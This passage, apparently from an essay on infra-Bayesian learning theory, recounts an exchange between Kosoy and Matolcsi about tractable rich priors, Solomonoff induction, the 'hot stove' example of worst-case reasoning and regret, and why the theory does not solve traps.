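Kosoy replied in the discussion of the essay that she finds it natural to assume a prior can be both rich and tractable. She argued that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works, and fails only because of unproved but widely believed limits on efficient computation. She also cited deep learning's broad abilities as evidence that simple algorithms can work across many domains. These are reasons to look for such a prior, but nobody has constructed one yet.

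Matolcsi also notes that the standard theory does better on one of the motivating examples than we might expect. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that if every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the others follow any pattern, even an incomputable one, Solomonoff induction still learns to predict the zeros. Whether it still works when every second bit is only probably 0 was an open question. Infra-Bayesian agents can still fall for false promises in Morse code if their prior gives too much weight to models in which such promises come true.

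### The hot stove

Another of Matolcsi's examples concerns worst-case reasoning itself. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it has no model of anything else. As long as the rest of its life goes as badly as it expects, it avoids the stove. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. These surprises are worth more than the pain of a burn, so the agent would do better than its model guaranteed even if it burned its hand, and low regret no longer requires it to avoid the stove.

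Kosoy objected that an agent would touch the stove only to explore, and that every learner must explore. An algorithm like UCB follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it has no reason to touch the stove unless such a hypothesis makes that worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring the stove. He thought it strange that good weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would act on what it had learned.

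Kosoy accepted that low regret alone does not rule out this behaviour and looked for a stronger requirement. She first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little random noise is added to the true model. She withdrew the proposal because several models can be true at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them.

Kosoy's counterexample uses the same penalties of 1 for a bad observation and 0.1 for a bad action. One policy always takes the good action, and another takes the bad action only after a good observation. If the model allows anything, both policies are optimal in the worst case, because the second policy's penalty of 0.1 after a good observation is still smaller than the penalty of 1 that either policy receives after a bad one. A more specific model, in which the bad action causes good observations, may favour the second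 policy. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

One suggested remedy is to add models that limit how bad everything else can be, such as a cap on the average loss from events unrelated to the stove. An agent having a good day would then conclude that a lower cap applied and keep avoiding the stove. Matolcsi objects that the average must be taken over some period. If the model fixes the period, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually exceed the cap. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, testing the hypothesis may involve too much loss. The same approach would allow a hypothesis that the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns everything it touches to gold, which the agent could check only by spending half its life being burned.

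Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps either. An ordinary environment is a robust model whose credal sets each contain one distribution, so a class that includes both arrangements of the two unlabelled doors is still unlearnable. Matolcsi treats traps as a separate problem that the theory was not designed to address. The agent built by Aryal and colleagues could avoid the catastrophic arm only because its designers had included a model of the danger. If they had included only safe worlds, its worst case would have contained no catastrophe, and it would have pulled the trapped arm, as the misinformed Bayesians did.
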